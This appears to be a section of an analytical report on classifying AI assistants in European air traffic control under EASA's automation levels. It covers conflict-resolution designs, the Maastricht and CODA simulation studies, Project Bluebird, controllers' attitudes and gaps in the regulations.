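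Shadow operations would provide almost no evidence about incapacitation because it is so rare. A developer needs about 3,000 independent takeovers without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one in 1,000. At one incapacitation per million hours, collecting that many in service would take three billion flight hours. The developer would have to stage the takeovers in simulators, with different aircraft weights, weather and failures, including the loss of the autopilot on the way into Frankfurt.

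## Digital assistants in air traffic control

In Issue 02, EASA names "conflict detection and resolution" as an example of Level 2A in air traffic control, but both of its worked air traffic cases are at Level 1. One predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend, and the other helps controllers space arriving aircraft by time instead of distance. The example and the cases are compatible because software that deals with conflicts can fall at any level from 1A to 2B, depending on what happens after it detects a conflict.

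### How controllers find and solve conflicts

A conflict is a predicted loss of separation between two aircraft. En-route controllers usually keep aircraft either at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically.

The planning controller can prevent a conflict by asking a neighbouring sector to send a flight at a different altitude. The executive controller resolves any remaining conflicts by giving an aircraft a new altitude, heading, speed or route, then checks that it complies. Supervisors monitor the wider traffic flow and watch for emergencies, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes.

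The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's air traffic research programme, describes software that already supports controllers by detecting conflicts, helping to resolve them and checking whether aircraft are following their clearances. Its accuracy depends on how well it predicts where each aircraft will be. For example, a tool that only extends the current tracks will miss a conflict caused by a climb that hasn't started yet.

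### One conflict, three designs

Suppose two airliners are flying level at 35,000 feet and 450 knots, one heading east and the other north. The eastbound aircraft is 60 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, and the northbound one is 63. They will be closest in about eight minutes, when they will be 2.1 nautical miles apart. Descending the northbound aircraft by 1,000 feet would solve the conflict and take about a minute.

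The first design is Level 1B: the system shows the conflict and suggests the descent, and the controller checks the suggestion and gives the clearance by radio. If the system only showed the conflict, it would be Level 1A.

In the second design, the control centre has agreed a rule in advance. If both aircraft are in level flight, neither has another conflict, and more than five minutes remain, the system solves the conflict itself. It displays the clearance for 30 seconds, then sends it to the aircraft by data link unless the controller cancels it. This fits Level 2A because the division of tasks is predefined and the controller can check each decision before it takes effect.

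The 30 seconds matter more than a similar delay would in a cockpit. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot regains control at once, whereas a controller who objects after the system has transmitted a clearance has to send a second one, to a crew that may already be descending. The right to intervene in every action is therefore much less useful after transmission.

In the third design, the controller and the system each handle some of the flights. The system predicts that traffic will rise from 20 flights to 28 and offers to take five more. The controller hands over the northbound aircraft but keeps the eastbound one, because its crew has a sick passenger and may need to divert. The system proposes the descent. The controller replies that another pilot has just reported severe turbulence at 34,000 feet, so the system suggests turning the northbound aircraft to pass behind the eastbound one,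 and the controller agrees. This is Level 2B, because they redivide the work, share information that one of them lacked and agree on a solution.

| Change to the design | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
| The system suggests a solution as well as showing the conflict | 1A to 1B |
| The system sends the clearance itself | 1B to 2A |
| The system sends it before the controller can check it | Unclear, as with the readback in Boeing's taxi system |
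| The controller and the system share information and redivide the flights as they work | 2A to 2B |
| The system handles more flights under the same rule | None |
| The system speaks to pilots instead of using data link | None |
| The predictions become more accurate | None |

Redividing flights by a fixed rule is harder to classify. For example, a centre could assign the system all overflights (flights that cross the sector without landing nearby) whenever there are more than 25 aircraft. The rule is predefined, but nobody knows in advance which flights it will reassign. Level 2A seems the better fit if the controller has no part in the change and never discusses it with the system.

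### Dividing the flights at Maastricht

Earlier European projects focused on advice, as in the first design. MAHALO examined whether a system should solve conflicts the way the controller would or in a way the controller can understand. ARTIMATION investigated whether transparent algorithms help controllers understand and accept a proposed solution.

de Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue that advice saves little work. A controller who checks whether a proposed solution is feasible may need as long as it would take to find one, so the automation resembles a trainee who needs constant supervision. They propose giving each flight entirely to either the controller or the automation, so that the two can work in parallel.

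Six controllers from the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-western Europe, tried sharing traffic with the automation in a simulator. After ten minutes of training, each worked a 95-minute scenario with 104 flights, of which 15 to 30 were present at any time. Coloured labels showed whether each flight was suggested for the controller or the automation, but the controllers could ignore the suggestions and move flights in either direction at any time. The automation kept its own flights apart by changing their altitudes. The controller had to resolve every conflict between an automated flight and one of their own, because the automation had no information about the controller's plans.

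Most of the controllers largely ignored the suggestions. They gave the automation at least half of the flights present, and sometimes all of them. Overall, they controlled flights manually for only 23% of the flight time. One controller found single manual flights difficult to handle in an otherwise automated area. Another, who had delegated almost everything, began redirecting flights by hand to test the automation, which de Rooij and colleagues suspect was a sign of boredom.

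A rough calculation helps to explain the trouble with mixed traffic. Twenty flights form 190 pairs. If the controller has five flights and the automation 15, the controller has both aircraft in 10 pairs, the automation has both in 105, and the remaining 75 pairs are mixed. If every pair were equally likely to conflict and the controller handled all mixed conflicts, a controller with a quarter of the flights would have to solve 85/190, or 45%, of the conflicts. With ten flights each, the share would be 76%.

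In real traffic, some pairs of flights are more likely to conflict than others. Giving the system a whole area or stream of traffic therefore produces fewer conflicts between its flights and the controller's than giving it flights scattered across the sector. This is less flexible, because the controller would have to hand over flights in groups.

The experiment shows live reallocation, always started by the controller, but not collaboration in EASA's sense. The automation displayed the clearances it had issued but not its intentions, and it could not discuss a conflict. It also followed simple rules without machine learning, so it has no EASA AI level.

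### CODA, an assistant that offers to take work

CODA, a SESAR project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, let the system start the reallocation. The idea was to predict when a controller would become overloaded and move work to AI tools beforehand. Veyrié and colleagues describe three modes:

| Mode | What the assistant does | Who starts a change |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The controller |
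| Proactive-Light | Recommends tasks that it could take | The system, but the controller has to approve |
| Proactive-Strong | Takes tasks and notifies the controller | The system, but the controller can veto |

To choose a mode, the assistant rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both now and in the near future. It then calculates a weighted average of the current and forecast ratings for each. With equal weights, traffic that is medium now and forecast to be high gets a score of (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. If the highest of the three scores stays above a threshold for long enough, the assistant becomes more active. It uses a lower threshold for stepping back, so that it does not keep switching between modes.

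Because the formula takes the highest score, a controller's stress alone could trigger a change even when traffic is light. But Veyrié and colleagues say elsewhere that mental state should count only when traffic or task load is also high. A developer would have to choose between the two rules.

A more serious problem arises if the measurement of the controller's mental state becomes unreliable. The assistant then has to leave Proactive-Strong, and under the transition rules it also drops from Proactive-Light to Manual. A loose sensor could therefore return work to the controller during a traffic peak, when they have the least capacity for it. It would be safer to leave existing tasks where they are, stop the assistant from taking new ones and tell the controller why.

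CODA's design also excludes anything related to separation. The assistant may recommend a speed change to smooth the traffic flow, but not to keep two aircraft apart. The controller handles flights in a detected or suspected conflict, so CODA would not act on the conflict in the example above. Veyrié and colleagues therefore say that CODA is not a mature Level 2B system.

### What the CODA simulation found

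The project tested a prototype in Madrid in March 2025. Four controllers from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) spoke to simulated pilots while traffic rose steadily, fell or peaked twice (Bonelli, 2025, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*).

For technical reasons, the prototype moved whole flights between the controller and the AI instead of individual tasks. A yellow circle marked the AI's flights. At the lower setting, the controller had to approve each transfer. At the higher one, the system assigned flights automatically and the controller could take them back.

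Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during traffic peaks. Mental workload did not change significantly, partly because the controllers were still learning the system and partly because they had to monitor the AI's flights. CODA's summary of its final results, however, lists workload among the improvements. Bonelli's account is more convincing because it explains a result that was unfavourable to the project.

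The workload result matters because the main reason for reallocating flights is to reduce overload. If a controller still has to watch the flights the AI has taken, reallocation changes the work more than it reduces it. The project also measured no gain in the number of flights handled. Four controllers are too few to settle either question, and CODA has only reached technology readiness level 2, a very early stage of research.

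The situation awareness result also needs caution because it comes from questionnaires, which are weaker evidence than a freeze test. It covers only the controller's awareness, so it does not show that the controller and the system had the same picture of the situation.

Access to the same data as controllers isn't enough to give a system their situation awareness. In the turbulence example, a system that transcribed the pilot's words correctly would still have to recognise that they ruled out its planned descent. One SESAR research call, published on CORDIS, however, assumes that access to the same data would be enough.

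### Project Bluebird

Britain's main project, Project Bluebird, instead starts by investigating whether an AI agent can control traffic competently at all. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's leading air traffic control provider. It has built a digital twin, a detailed simulation of UK airspace in which AI agents can practise.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how the project adapted the assessment from NATS's basic course for trainee controllers so that AI agents can take it. People remain part of the assessment because good controlling is hard to quantify. An agent could keep every pair of aircraft five miles apart and still control badly, for example by giving pilots many unnecessary instructions.

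The assessment is a sensible first step, since an agent should be competent before it shares a sector with a controller. But it covers only the fundamentals, and a trainee who passes a basic course still has much to learn before handling real traffic. It also does not test teamwork. To support a claim of Level 2B, the assessors would have to put an agent and a controller in the same sector, change the division of flights halfway through and see whether both noticed the same problems.

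According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), the project also aims to carry out the world's first live shadow trial of a sector. As in shadow operations with a virtual co-pilot, the agent would receive real traffic data without controlling the traffic. However, once the agent and the controller choose different solutions, the aircraft follow the controller's, so nobody can observe the outcome of the agent's. The digital twin could help by simulating that outcome.

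The three projects therefore cover different parts of the problem:

| Project | Live reallocation | Who starts it | Evidence of shared awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht experiment | Yes, of flights | Controller | None |
| CODA simulation | Yes, of flights | System or controller | Only controllers' answers to questionnaires |
| Project Bluebird's assessment | Not its purpose | Not applicable | None |

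### What controllers and service providers want

Before the experiment, most of the Maastricht controllers said that they trusted automation and that it reduced their workload, but they felt strongly that a human should ultimately be in charge. They were willing to share or give up routine tasks and long-term planning, but preferred to keep short-term decisions. They liked the idea of automating the transfer of flights to the next sector, as long as they could reject a transfer or make one early.

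The controllers trusted the experimental system very little after the short training session, but they considered the concept acceptable after the full scenario. A survey of controllers who have never used such a system may therefore underestimate how readily they would accept it and how much they would come to rely on it.

CODA's designers held three workshops with controllers in Toulouse. The controllers wanted to see what the assistant was doing and to keep their authority, without having to monitor the assistant as an extra task. These wishes conflict to some extent, since a display that shows everything the assistant does also takes time to read. The designers compromised by showing a short reason whenever a task is reassigned and giving details only on request.

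IFATCA is trying to influence the technology more than to keep it out. IFATCA (2025) uses EASA's list of abilities for collaboration, including negotiation, as a set of design considerations, and argues that organisations need to embrace change. In an earlier paper, IFATCA reported that a working group had drafted guidance to educate members and contribute to regulation and certification. IFATCA is more open to the technology than the pilots' associations, which want humans to keep making all decisions, possibly because controllers have much less decision-making automation than pilots and so have more routine work to hand over.

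Service providers are also considering staffing and capacity. The Maastricht centre is developing a system called ARGOS that would handle routine flights and leave the complex ones to controllers. According to de Rooij and colleagues, ARGOS is explicitly not intended to replace the controller completely. But the centre could use the time saved to run larger or busier sectors with the same number of staff, and in the long term a computer could replace one of the two controllers in a sector.

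Enlarging the sector could undo the benefit to the controller. Suppose a controller can handle 20 flights and the system takes eight of them. With 12 left, the controller has time to supervise the system. If the provider then enlarges the sector until the controller has 20 again, the controller no longer has time to supervise, and will suddenly have 28 or more flights if the system fails. The provider should therefore base the traffic limit on what the controller can handle after a failure, or show that the system can hand its flights back slowly enough.

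Replacing the planner with a computer would also remove a human cross-check, as in a single-pilot cockpit. The change would be less extreme than in a cockpit, because one controller already works a sector alone when traffic is light, and a colleague is usually in the same room. But the planner is most useful in heavy traffic, which is also when the provider would want the computer to take over the role.

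Official plans leave time to work on these problems. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, European air traffic management is expected to be at automation level 0 in 2030 and level 2 by 2035. These levels are on SESAR's own scale, so the 2035 date is not a forecast for EASA's Level 2. *Human-AI Teaming - Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (2025), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, finds current levels of automation insufficient for effective teaming between people and AI.

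### The gap in the rules

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 sets the common requirements for Europe's air traffic service providers. EASA says in Issue 02 that the regulation contains no human factors requirements for designing equipment or introducing new technology. The regulation instead covers matters such as controllers' stress, fatigue and rosters. Air traffic control has no equivalent of CS 25.1302, the cockpit rule on managing pilot errors, to which EASA could attach its new objectives.

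Yet later in Issue 02, EASA says that this regulation and the 2023 rules on air traffic equipment "open the path" to Levels 1 and 2. The two statements are compatible if the second means only that the rules don't exclude such systems. A provider may propose a Level 2 assistant, but the rules don't specify how to show that controllers can work with it.

The provider must carry out a safety assessment that includes the people affected by a change. EASA points out that this assessment covers people from the perspective of safety and not necessarily of human factors. In the second design above, for example, the assessment should cover what happens if the controller misses the 30-second display, but no detailed rule requires the provider to test how often controllers miss it when they are busy at the other end of the sector.

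The Basic Regulation already requires air traffic systems to take account of the limits of human performance, so only the detail is missing. For now, EASA refers applicants to guidance, including SESAR's process for assessing human performance. But the compliance material for the 2017 regulation that EASA says may need to change for AI covers software assurance, the monitoring of changes and the training of technicians, none of which deals specifically with how controllers work with a system.

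The UK Civil Aviation Authority finds more guidance in the regulation than EASA does. In its review of an assistant for en-route controllers, published by the SafeTeam Consortium, it says that the regulation gives guidance on "human factors integration and system usability". It may have meant providers' general duty to manage safety, which can include usability, while EASA was looking for design requirements. The UK authority also refers developers to its own guidance on controllers' workload, trust and interfaces, which applicants elsewhere in Europe could use.

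Little seems to have changed in the binding rules since Issue 02. EASA plans to amend the 2017 regulation and both 2023 regulations on equipment through its AI rulemaking task, but the second NPA, which is to propose these amendments, had still not been published in September 2026. Without them, no air traffic rule would make the specification on human-centred design in NPA 2025-07 binding.

EASA has been updating the equipment rules separately. Its *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025) presents new compliance material for the certification and declaration of air traffic equipment, with comments due by January 2026. EASA's *NPA 2025-10* (2025) would revise the detailed specifications for ground equipment. Its stated aims are safety, efficiency and proportionality, so it may not supply the missing human factors requirements.

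The UK authority said that national regulators have no specific certification route even for purely advisory tools. The assistant it reviewed forecasts how complex a sector's traffic will be, which would probably make it Level 1A. The authority found that the assistant gave no measure of its uncertainty, could not detect whether its forecasts were getting worse over time and did not allow for differences in procedures between regions such as London and Scotland. A system that used these forecasts to decide when to take flights from a controller would have the same three weaknesses.

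The same review identified a "liability gap", meaning that there is no agreed division of responsibility between the developer, the service provider and the controller if the assistant contributes to an incident. Liability currently falls on the controller who makes the decision, which becomes harder to defend once the system sends clearances itself. A fairer division would make the developer responsible for showing that the display always identifies who is controlling each flight, and the provider responsible for showing that its controllers notice when this changes at the traffic levels it plans to run.
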